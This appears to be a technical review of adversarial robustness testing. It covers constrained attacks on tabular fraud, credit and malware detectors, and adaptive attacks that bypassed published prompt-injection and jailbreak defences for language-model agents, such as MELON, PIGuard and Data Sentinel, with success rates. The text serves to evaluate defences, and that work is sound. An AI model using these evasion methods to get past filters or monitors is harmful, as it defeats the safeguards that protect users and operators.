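Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant with a monthly income of $3,000, monthly debt payments of $1,200 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. The gradient shows that lowering the ratio would help most, so PGD lowers it to 0.35 and barely changes the other two fields. The model approves the new record, but the record is impossible because 1,200 divided by 3,000 is still 0.40. A valid attack changes something the applicant controls and then recomputes the ratio. If the applicant pays off a small loan that costs $150 a month, the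 payments fall to $1,050 and the ratio to 0.35.

Data types and units also cause problems. Models usually receive a category such as employment type as a row of zeros and ones, for example (1, 0, 0) for a salaried employee. A gradient step can turn this into (0.7, 0.3, 0), which matches no type of employment, and rounding it gives (1, 0, 0) again. Developers also tend to rescale numerical fields to between 0 and 1. A change of 0.03 then means $600 a month in an income field that goes up to $20,000, but 0.3 of a child in a field that counts up to ten children.

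*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts domain constraints, the rules a record must satisfy to be possible, into four types. Immutability constraints cover the fields the attacker can't change, such as those a lender fills in itself. Boundary constraints set each field's minimum and maximum values. Type constraints specify whether a field holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category. Relationship constraints connect fields. For example, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, and a web address can't be shorter than the hostname inside it.

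The tester's list of constraints should match those the deployed system enforces. An applicant can't submit a false ratio if the bank computes it, but if the bank takes the ratio from a form without checking it, the impossible record above is a real attack. Some systems quarantine records that break a rule, and the tester should include this check inside the system boundary.

### Two ways to get the wrong number

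Suppose a tester attacks 100 applications that a model correctly rejects. An attack that ignores the constraints gets 60 of them approved, but 45 of those 60 altered records are impossible. If the tester counts all 60 as successes, the measured robust accuracy is 40%. If the tester counts the 45 impossible records as failed attacks, it is 85%. A second attack, which respects the constraints, gets 50 applications approved, and no valid change would get the other 50 approved. The true robust accuracy is therefore 50%, so the first count understated it by 10 percentage points and the second overstated it by 35.

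The second error is easy to miss because checking for validity is necessary. But checking afterwards doesn't make up for an attack that never searched for valid records.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, measured how large this error can be. One neural network for credit scoring, RLN, correctly flagged 68.3% of the bad loans. It still flagged 68.3% under an attack that ignored the constraints, with invalid outputs counted as failed attacks, but 0.0% under an attack that respected them. The error can also reverse a ranking and lead a buyer to choose the wrong network. Among detectors of phishing addresses, RLN scored 90.1% and another network, STG, scored 59.6% under the attack that ignored the constraints. Under the attack that respected them, RLN scored 10.8% and STG 58.0%.

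### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The constrained attack in these tests was the Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA. It runs a fast gradient attack, CAPGD, on every record, then a slower evolutionary search, MOEVA, on the records where CAPGD fails. "Adaptive" means that CAPGD adjusts its step size according to the search's progress, not that the attack is tailored to a particular defence.

CAPGD turns each constraint into a penalty, a number that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from it:

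$$\text{penalty}(a\le b)=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad \text{penalty}(a=b)=|a-b|$$

The impossible loan record has a penalty of |0.35 − 0.40| = 0.05. CAPGD then looks for a record $x$ that maximises the model's loss minus all the penalties:

$$L(f(x),y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}(x,\omega_i)$$

where each $\omega_i$ is one constraint. The search goes as follows:

1. CAPGD starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the perturbation budget.
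2. It takes a step along the gradient and adds part of its previous move, which keeps it from changing direction too abruptly.
3. It pulls the record back inside the budget.
4. It repairs the record by recomputing every field that a formula determines. If a step has moved the debt payments to $1,140 and the ratio to 0.33, the repair sets the ratio to 0.38.
5. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if the loss has risen in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

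The repair works only for rules that give a field an exact value. For other rules, such as the one on open accounts, the search has to rely on the penalties. CAA therefore checks every final record against all the constraints and the budget before it counts a wrong label as a success. When Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD without the repair, a credit-scoring network called TabNet kept 30.4% accuracy instead of 6.3%. On the phishing and hospital data, the repair made almost no difference.

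MOEVA keeps a population of altered versions of one record. In each generation, it combines and randomly changes these versions to produce 100 new ones. It selects for versions that lower the model's score for the right answer, stay close to the original and break few constraints. It uses the model's probabilities but no gradients. With the standard 100 generations, it makes 10,000 calls to the model per record, far more than the three applications on the loan sheet above, so the tester needs a copy of the model.

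Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five kinds of neural network and four tasks. They attacked only inputs from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or bad loans. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five networks.

| | Phishing addresses | Credit scoring | Botnet traffic | Survival in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 63 | 28 | 756 | 186 |
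| Relationship constraints | 14 | 10 | 360 | 30 |
| Accuracy before attack | 92.5–94.4% | 66.4–69.5% | 95.1–97.8% | 72.3–79.7% |
| After CAPGD | 10.9–72.6% | 0.2–55.5% | 95.1–97.8% | 10.2–65.1% |
| After MOEVA | 17.5–58.2% | 0.8–55.4% | 0.0–95.3% | 13.9–68.8% |
| After CAA | 8.9–58.0% | 0.0–53.6% | 0.0–95.3% | 5.3–63.8% |
| MOEVA run time, seconds | 70–165 | 49–124 | 98–157 | 48–77 |
| CAA run time, seconds | 17–73 | 10–83 | 110–182 | 25–59 |

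CAPGD alone took at most 9 seconds. CAA, which runs CAPGD first, was up to five times faster than MOEVA and lowered accuracy by up to 21.7 points more. CAPGD never succeeded on the botnet data, so running it there only added time. A tester who used only gradient attacks would have concluded that all five botnet detectors were completely robust, but MOEVA reduced one detector's accuracy to 0.0%.

Two further results show that CAA can also stop too early. RLN kept 94.0% accuracy on the botnet data after the standard search, but fell below 40% when MOEVA ran for 200 generations and to zero at 1,000. On credit scoring, measured robust accuracy sometimes rose with a larger perturbation budget, as when STG scored 38.5% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. True robust accuracy can't rise this way, because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows, so the attack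 must have missed successes that it found at the smaller budget.

CAPGD's advantage over its predecessor, CPGD, is also less certain than the 2024 results suggest. In those results, CPGD left RLN's accuracy on credit scoring at 68.3%, while CAPGD cut it to 0.2%. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), reports that CPGD was the stronger attack on the same type of network and data, with accuracy at 1.9% under CPGD and 26.5% under CAPGD. The results evidently depend heavily on the implementation. Since both attacks take only seconds, a tester can run both and count an attack on a record as successful if either one succeeds.

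### What TabularBench found

*Tabular Bench* presents a benchmark that uses CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks. It covers the same four tasks and adds malware detection, with 24,222 fields per program. Its main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples along with ordinary records.

The benefit of adversarial training varied widely between networks. On credit scoring, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. When Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic records from a generator called TVAE to VIME's training, its accuracy under CAA reached 66.1%. Its overall accuracy on ordinary applications was 62.8%, down from 65.1% with adversarial training alone. No generator was best for every task and network. The simplest method, Cutmix, which fills half the fields of a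 record from another record of the same class, was best in 7 of 20 combinations.

The 2023 paper also reports that adversarial training helped even though its training examples ignored the domain constraints. Attacks that ignore these constraints can therefore be useful for training a model even if they are misleading when used to test it.

A poor model can have high robust accuracy in TabularBench, because the benchmark attacks only the class that the system should stop. One credit-scoring network scored 100% under attack because it refused every applicant. Simonetto and colleagues exclude such collapsed models from their main comparison, but less extreme cases are harder to spot. Adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 11.0% to 91.8%, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses. Reports should therefore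 give the error rate on legitimate records alongside robust accuracy.

CAA barely affected the malware detectors, which scored between 93% and 97% even without adversarial training. These networks may be robust, or the search may have been too short for 24,222 fields. The botnet result makes the second explanation plausible.

### Does the change have to be hard to notice?

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five gradient attacks from image research on 11 data sets, using logistic regression and three neural networks. It measures how often each attack succeeds and how hard its changes are to notice. This second measure, imperceptibility, has four properties. Proximity is the distance from the original record. Sparsity is the number of changed fields. Deviation is how far the change departs from the usual pattern of the data, including the correlations between fields.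 Sensitivity divides each change by the field's standard deviation, so a change counts for more in a field that normally varies little.

On census records and on data used to predict reoffending, the three attacks with a fixed budget per field succeeded more often than the two that minimize the overall change. On electricity data, nearly every attack had a success rate close to 100% on most models. The two transformer networks generally withstood larger changes than logistic regression and a simple neural network did.

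Effectiveness and imperceptibility conflict here because of how the attacks work. A fixed-budget attack such as FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes almost every field by the same amount and has poor sparsity. An attack that minimises the total change can leave fields that don't help it nearly unchanged. But He and colleagues' comparison may be unfair to one such attack, Carlini–Wagner, because they gave it only ten optimisation steps for each value of its constant, whereas it commonly runs for hundreds or thousands on images.

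A change that is hard to notice may still produce a record that could not exist. In the loan example, changing only the ratio gives better sparsity than changing both the payments and the ratio, but only the second change gives a valid record. TabAttackBench counts any wrong label as a success, even if the record could not exist, and none of its five attacks handles relationships between fields. Its high success rates may therefore overstate vulnerability.

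Imperceptibility matters most when a person, such as a loan officer, reviews the records. Even then, it isn't clear which measure of imperceptibility to use. Simonetto and colleagues observed in 2024 that nobody had checked the proposed measures against human judgement.

### Budgets in money

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* argues for limiting the cost of changing an input $x$ to $x'$ instead of the distance between them, and formalizes this limit as a budget, $c(x,x')\le\epsilon$. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, for example, has a price but no natural distance. Costs can be defined for any type of field, added up across fields, and set differently for raising and lowering a value.

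To weigh successes by their value, the paper also defines the attacker's utility as the gain from a successful record minus the cost of making it:

$$u(x')=g(x')-c(x,x')$$

An attack counts only if this profit reaches a chosen margin $\tau$. The invented example below compares the two rules on three fraudulent payments, with a cost budget of $275 and a margin of zero.

| Amount stolen | Cost of getting past the detector | Counts under the cost budget | Counts under the profit rule |
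|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $250 | Yes | No, loses $50 |
| $500 | $100 | Yes | Yes, earns $400 |
| $2,000 | $300 | No | Yes, earns $1,700 |

Two of the three attacks succeed under each rule, but the successful ones steal $700 under the cost budget and $2,500 under the profit rule. A bank that defends only against attacks within the cost budget could miss the most expensive fraud. In the paper's experiments on three data sets, defences trained with equal weight on every record could make a model weaker against profit-seeking attackers. Defences trained against profit-seeking attackers worked well against both kinds of attacker.

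The defender doesn't know the attacker's costs, but the paper argues that a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. It also suggests reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from detection, which accounts for the risk that a reviewer becomes suspicious. A tester who can't estimate any prices can use a distance instead, but should state what it allows in ordinary units, such as dollars of income.

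The paper also drops the usual requirement that the right answer stay the same. An applicant who pays off a loan may really have become a safer borrower, and then the bank makes no mistake by approving the application. If the applicant plans to borrow the money again the next day, the bank has accepted a risk it meant to refuse. The record is the same in both cases, so anyone testing a loan model has to specify in the threat model which behaviour counts as an attack.

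The paper finds affordable attacks by treating records as points in a network, where each link is a single change with a price. The search explores the most promising record first and needs the model's scores but not its gradients. This can be slow. In the CAA experiments, a search of this type called BF* took 10,472 seconds on one hospital model, while CAA took 25 seconds. BF* beat CAA in one of the 20 combinations, by 0.6 percentage points.

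### Tree ensembles

Many deployed tabular models are tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, rather than neural networks. In TabularBench's comparison on ordinary records, the tree ensemble XGBoost separated the two classes better than all five neural networks on four of the five tasks. Yet neither TabularBench nor TabAttackBench attacks any tree ensembles, so their results provide little evidence about the robustness of one used by a bank or insurer.

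Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds these numbers up. Take a loan model with three small trees that approves an application if the total is above zero:

| Question | Yes | No | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the debt-to-income ratio below 0.36? | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.40, so −0.5 |
| Is the credit history at least 5 years long? | +0.2 | −0.3 | 6 years, so +0.2 |
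| Is the card balance below $2,000? | +0.3 | −0.1 | $2,400, so −0.1 |

The total is −0.4, and the bank refuses. Lowering the ratio from 0.40 to 0.38 doesn't change the total, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Once the ratio drops below 0.36, the total jumps to +0.5. With an income of $3,000, this requires debt payments below $1,080, which the applicant can reach by paying off the $150 loan.

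Three questions allow only eight combinations of answers, but 300 trees with eight leaves each have up to $8^{300}$ combinations of leaves, a number with 271 digits. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 how to encode this problem for an exact solver, with a yes-or-no variable for each question and each leaf. The solver must choose exactly one leaf in every tree, and the answers must be consistent. For example, if a ratio is below 0.30, it must also be below 0.36. The solver looks for the smallest or cheapest edit to the record that changes the decision.

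Domain constraints can go into the same problem. The ratio has to be rewritten first, because solvers of this kind handle only linear rules and dividing one field by another isn't linear. Instead of checking whether the ratio is below 0.36, the solver can check whether the payments are below 0.36 times the income, which is an equivalent linear rule.

If the solver proves that no change within the budget works, that proof certifies the record, as in the exact tests of small image classifiers. On a large ensemble, the solver may not finish. A faster method starts from any valid record that gets the wrong label and moves to neighbouring combinations of leaves, keeping each move that brings it closer to the original record. It can find good attacks but can't prove that none exist.

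A tester without access to the trees can use MOEVA if the system returns scores, because MOEVA works on any type of model. Scores that stay constant over wide ranges of input values are less useful for guiding the search, so MOEVA may need larger random changes to cross a threshold.

If the system returns only a decision, the tester can adapt the label-only search used on images, but points on the line between a refused record and an approved one may be invalid. Suppose the refused applicant has an income of $3,000 and payments of $1,200, and the approved one has an income of $5,000 and payments of $1,000. Their payment-to-income ratios are 0.40 and 0.20. Halfway between them, the income is $4,000, the payments are $1,100 and the averaged ratio is 0.30, but the real ratio is 0.275. The tester has to recompute fields that depend on others before every query, and can't average categories.

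With trees, changing one field at a time is often a good start because each threshold applies to a single field. If payments of $1,000 pass and $1,200 fail, repeated halving finds the threshold to within $10 in five queries. Changing single fields misses attacks that require two changes at once, so the tester should try combinations next. The applicant on the loan sheet can submit only three applications, too few for this search, and so needs a substitute model.

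Simonetto and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between three types of neural network for credit scoring and found that none was reliably the best substitute. A tester should therefore use several substitutes, including a tree ensemble if the target might be one.

### From the record to the real object

The attacks so far work in feature space, meaning they change a record's fields directly. In practice, an attacker works in problem space by changing a program or making a payment, and the system computes the record from that. Software can easily turn a program into a list of fields, but there may be no program that produces a given list. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

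Pierazzi and colleagues gave a general account of such attacks in 2020, setting four conditions. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the object must still serve its purpose, it must look plausible on inspection, and the change must survive pre-processing, such as a tool that removes unused code. They demonstrated the approach on Android malware by adding pieces of code from harmless apps.

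Suppose a malware detector's fields record which system functions a program uses. A feature-space attack might change those fields to add function A and remove function B. If the malware needs B to steal passwords, removing B stops it from stealing them. If A comes with borrowed code, that code may also add functions C and D, which could make the detector more likely to flag the program. The tester therefore has to build the changed program, extract all its fields again, submit it to the detector, and run it in an isolated environment to see whether it still works.

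Payments have similar side effects. Suppose a fraud model divides each payment by the average of the account's last ten, and a $2,000 payment follows ten of $200. The result is 10. To lower it to 5, the attacker must raise the average to $400, which could take ten new payments of $400. This is one small change to one field in feature space, but in problem space it means moving $4,000 in payments that the model also scores.

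Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier work by Dyrmishi and others, which found that feature-space attacks with constraints take far fewer resources than building real objects. But if the tester leaves out a constraint, a record can satisfy all the others and still correspond to no working program. A reasonable compromise is to search in feature space, then build real objects for a random sample of the successful attacks. If many of them can't exist, the tester adds the missing constraints and runs the search again.

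The table gives a starting attack for each type of model and access. All of them need the domain constraints in written form first.

| Model and access | Starting attack | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, parameters available | CAA | Run MOEVA for ten times as many generations |
| Neural network, scores only | MOEVA, up to the query budget | Transfer from several substitutes |
| Tree ensemble, trees available | Exact solver with the constraints built in | If the solver runs out of time, search neighbouring combinations of leaves |
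| Tree ensemble, scores only | MOEVA, or best-first search if changes have known prices | Larger random changes; transfer from other tree ensembles |
| Any model, decision only | Search one field at a time, recomputing dependent fields | Combinations of fields; transfer from several substitutes |
| Any model, only a few submissions | Transfer from several substitutes, including a tree ensemble | Repeat the search on a copy without the limit |
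| Detector of malware or fraud, any access | One of the attacks above, then a real program or payment for a sample of successes | Change the real object directly and extract its fields after each change |

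## Why tests without adaptive attacks overstate robustness

The attacks in the last three sections are starting points. When one of them fails, the system may be robust, or the attack may be poorly suited to it. A poor fit is likely when the attack is older than the defence or runs on its default settings, and the attack's failure then makes the system look more robust than it is.

### Why an attack can fail on a weak system

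The best-studied cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't lead to its adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Gradients shatter when a defence includes a step that has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 110 and 111 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But with a budget of 8, the attacker can raise 110 to 118, which the defence rounds to 128, turning a change of 8 into a change of 32.

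Stochastic gradients come from randomness, such as a random crop before each classification. A gradient computed on one crop may be wrong for the next. If raising a pixel's value helps the attack on 60% of crops and hurts it by the same amount on the rest, an attack that uses one crop per step will move that pixel the wrong way 40% of the time.

When a defence puts the image through a long series of computations, for example to clean it up a little at a time, the gradients vanish or explode and can't guide an attack. The overall gradient is the product of the steps' gradients. If each of 50 steps halves it, about $10^{-15}$ of its original size is left, and if each step doubles it, it grows by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

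An attack can also fail because its loss ignores part of the defence. For example, a system may have a classifier and a separate detector that rejects suspicious images. Ordinary PGD raises the classifier's loss but doesn't account for the detector. If it fools the classifier on 95 of 100 images and the detector rejects 93 of those, the tester will report a success rate of 2%, although an attack whose loss covered both parts might have succeeded on many more images.

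Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection, has two parts of this kind. It tells a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and it rejects the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. When Nasr and colleagues attacked it with reinforcement learning, their score combined how likely the main model was to produce the attacker's desired output with how likely the second model was to repeat the secret word, giving the latter 1.5 times the weight.

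Some defences do well because they have been trained on the attacks used to test them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on prompt injections that included many written by an attacker model, which had settled on two templates. After training, the average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but those five included the two templates. The success rate of another of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an evolutionary search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases. A test that used only the two templates would have missed both the rise and the search's success.

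Finally, a test may allow too few attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against coding agents that run on Claude Opus 4.5. The attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A test that allowed one attempt would therefore have missed most of the cases in which an attacker could succeed within a hundred. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, because if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time.

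### The record for image classifiers

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed high robustness to adaptive white-box attacks but did not prove it.

Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The attacks stayed within the limits set in each paper and cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%. Three of those six papers also proposed adding adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences without it. The seventh defence kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. In theory its accuracy should have been 0%, but imperfections in the implementation made the best attack fail.

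The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. One generated new PGD attacks throughout training and kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The other took most of its attacks from an earlier model or from single-step methods, and kept 15% at about half that budget. In its original paper, the first defence had also passed all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

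Even tests described as adaptive can be too weak, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 with the thirteen defences mentioned at the start.

Testing got worse when researchers turned to language models, according to Nasr and colleagues. For images, PGD takes little compute and finds adversarial examples far better than a person could. Language models have no equally reliable automatic attack, so many researchers who proposed defences reused fixed lists of old attack prompts or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. For most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues went on to attack, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

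### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published attacks on twelve defences. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence. They followed each defence's original test procedure and added some benchmarks of their own, so the attacks' success rates aren't always comparable between defences. They checked the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

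The team attacked four of the defences mainly with reinforcement learning. RPO adds a system prompt optimised to block jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model to resist them. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. GCG, which the team tried only on RPO, succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions inside data, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, and succeeded in every case.

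Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to switch the model from one task to another without alerting the detector. The two tasks were judging whether a text was positive or negative and detecting spam, and the attacker tried the switch in both directions. Each way, the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

The other eight defences protect agents, and the team tested them in AgentDojo with evolutionary search and human attackers. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. It succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, whether or not the agent also finished the user's. When the defence was a filter, the search had access to the filter's decision on each text and its confidence score, which outsiders often can't see.

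The table gives results for seven of these eight defences. All columns except the last are for agents running on Gemini-2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template.

| Defence | How it works | Honest tasks finished | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
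| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

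The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Search succeeded in 96% of cases, after a median of 37 queries. Against the ordinary Llama model, it succeeded in 100% of cases, after a median of 14 queries, so the training made the search longer but barely reduced its success rate.

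A static test can also make a defence look effective when the model itself was already resistant. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates as low as 1% in static tests and above 95% under a search-based attack. The 1% was for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model with a static rate of only 5% without the defence. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static rate from 30% to 28%.

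The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have had a perfect attack success rate of 0%. But search succeeded on the undefended model in 75% of cases.

Results on GPT-5 Mini complicate the paper's conclusion that defences based on prompting add no robustness. Search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting, compared with 75% without it. Results varied a lot between runs, so part of this gap may be luck. Nasr and colleagues predict that running more searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they have not shown this.

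Attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. After the agent's normal run, MELON runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the same action appears in both runs, MELON treats it as caused by planted text. On Llama-3.3 70B, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. When the attacker model was given a description of MELON, it quickly found ways to write texts that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

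PIGuard resisted attacks best in this group, but it cut the number of legitimate tasks that Gemini-2.5 Pro completed from 72 to 38 out of 97. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay resistant if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. They conclude that all the filters seriously harm ordinary work, but in their own results PromptGuard lowers Gemini's completion rate by only two percentage points.

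### What the human attackers add

In the comparison described earlier, the contest's participants together succeeded on all 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while evolutionary search succeeded on 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and search did better than the other two. Search had only one run per case, and Nasr and colleagues find it plausible that several runs would have helped it considerably.

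The contest's detailed tables make the defences look much stronger because they divide successes by submissions. Against MELON on Gemini-2.5 Flash, for example, 0.3% of submissions succeeded. This low rate should not reassure an operator if an attacker needs only one success, because the other 99.7% include failed attempts by people who later succeeded. The rates also depend on who took part in each challenge. On the same model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, which does not mean that the filter helped the attackers.

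A few entries are 0.0%, including MELON on Gemini-2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the Protect AI challenge, both with and without the filter. This seems to contradict the claim that participants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain it, since one success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. A difference in the rules could also explain it, since the contest required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the paper's main results count the attacker's task alone. The October 2025 version doesn't give the number of submissions, so neither explanation can be confirmed, and a 0.0% is not evidence that every attack failed.

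### Tests by other researchers in 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker far less to work with. Its program, which builds on AgentDojo, receives only the number of times a planted text succeeded, not the agent's replies or the filter's score. The text also has to work for several different user requests. In each of six rounds, a language model takes the five best texts so far, predicts what kind of defence is present and writes one new text.

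Even so, the fixed attack had made most of the filters look more robust than they were. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, which removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI. The effect was smaller on Gemini-2.5 Flash, where PIGuard's rate rose only to 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so, as with GPT-5 Mini, a low success rate with a filter in place is little evidence that the filter works.

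These rates are well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured for PIGuard, but the two tests used different models and attackers. Nasr and colleagues' attacker had up to 800 queries and could see the filter's score, while the other attacker had six rounds and a count of successes. The rates in both tests therefore depend on the model and the attacker as well as on PIGuard.

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack, mostly against weak defences. Ma and colleagues explain that their rules require the final text to differ from every text the search started from, so AutoDojo can't reuse one that already works, as a real attacker could. Testers can correct for this by also running the fixed attacks and counting a case as broken if any attack breaks it, as with the pooled results for images.

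He et al., whose training experiment appears above, tested seven existing defences on two small models. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. Switching to the adaptive attack raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

However, the two rates come from different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. To save computation, the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which the researchers picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. This selection could account for part of the rise.

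Comparing results within each set avoids this problem. On the 420 cases, PIGuard lowered the fixed attacks' average success rate on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%. On the 40 cases, the adaptive attacks' average success rate was 32.1% with no defence and 33.8% with PIGuard, so the filter no longer helped. The selection of the 40 cases can't easily explain this, because picking cases where the undefended model fails should, if anything, make a defence look more useful.

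The same experiments tested a new defence, RETA, which trains the agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. Adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, and the best of them succeeded in 7.5% of cases, or 3 out of 40. These are good results against attacks that actually searched for ways past the defence. But He and colleagues both built the defence and chose the attacks, and with only 40 cases, a single case changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

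### Whether the budgets are realistic

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computation because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is far less secure than a good cipher.

An operator can fairly object that its own attackers have fewer resources than those in the tests. A system may ban an account after a few suspicious messages, and it needn't reveal a filter's confidence score. A defence that slows the search may also stop attackers who run out of queries. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 14 queries against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard. An attacker limited to 20 queries would therefore keep more than half of the successes against Spotlighting but fewer than half of those against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues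 accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

The objection is weaker when attackers can practise on their own copy of a defence. Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's filter, search for a working attack for as long as they like, and submit only the finished text. The search can also be short, as six rounds of AutoDojo were enough to expose weaknesses in several defences.

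Testers who doubt that real attackers have large budgets should still use an adaptive attack. A static test tries a single fixed text written for an earlier system, but real attackers can try others. If the expected attacker has 20 attempts, the tester should run an adaptive attack with 20 attempts and report the result next to that of a longer search.

### Defences that the attacks left out

The twelve defences don't include the designs with the best claim to resist prompt injection. CaMeL, for example, plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, and tracks where each piece of data came from. Both Nasr and colleagues and He and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar plan-then-execute designs. Nasr and colleagues did so because an attack on them is bound to fail in most of the chosen cases, since planted text can't add a step to a plan that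 already exists. The twelve broken defences therefore provide little evidence about this approach.

Nasr and colleagues reply that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Published figures for CaMeL suggest a modest loss. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But in Ma and colleagues' tests of ten defences, CaMeL reduced ordinary usefulness more than any other on four of five models, although it was also the most effective.

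Ma and colleagues attacked four defences that limit an agent's actions, and these mostly held up. DRIFT limits the agent to a course of action derived from the user's request and has a language model look for instructions that conflict with it. AutoDojo more than doubled the attack's success rate against DRIFT on several models, but to no more than 9.0%. CaMeL and ROPE, a design by some of the same researchers, track where information comes from, so rewording an attack shouldn't help as long as their rules are right.

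Filters do especially badly when the user's request, such as "do everything on my to-do list", leaves the action itself to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo beat PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases, but in only 17.3% of cases where the request spelled everything out. DRIFT and Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, kept AutoDojo's success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. This is partly because, for many open-ended requests, they let the agent read but not act, which also prevents it from doing what the user asked.

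CaMeL did less well on another benchmark. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence that fixes in advance which actions the user has authorised and what information may influence them. The paper tested several defences against an iterative attack that it also calls AutoDojo, in cases where the attacker supplies tools alongside the legitimate ones. Adapting the attack raised its success rate from 41.0% to 86.3% with no defence, from 12.5% to 29.5% with MELON and from 10.8% to 26.3% with CaMeL. The rate with APEX stayed at 0%.

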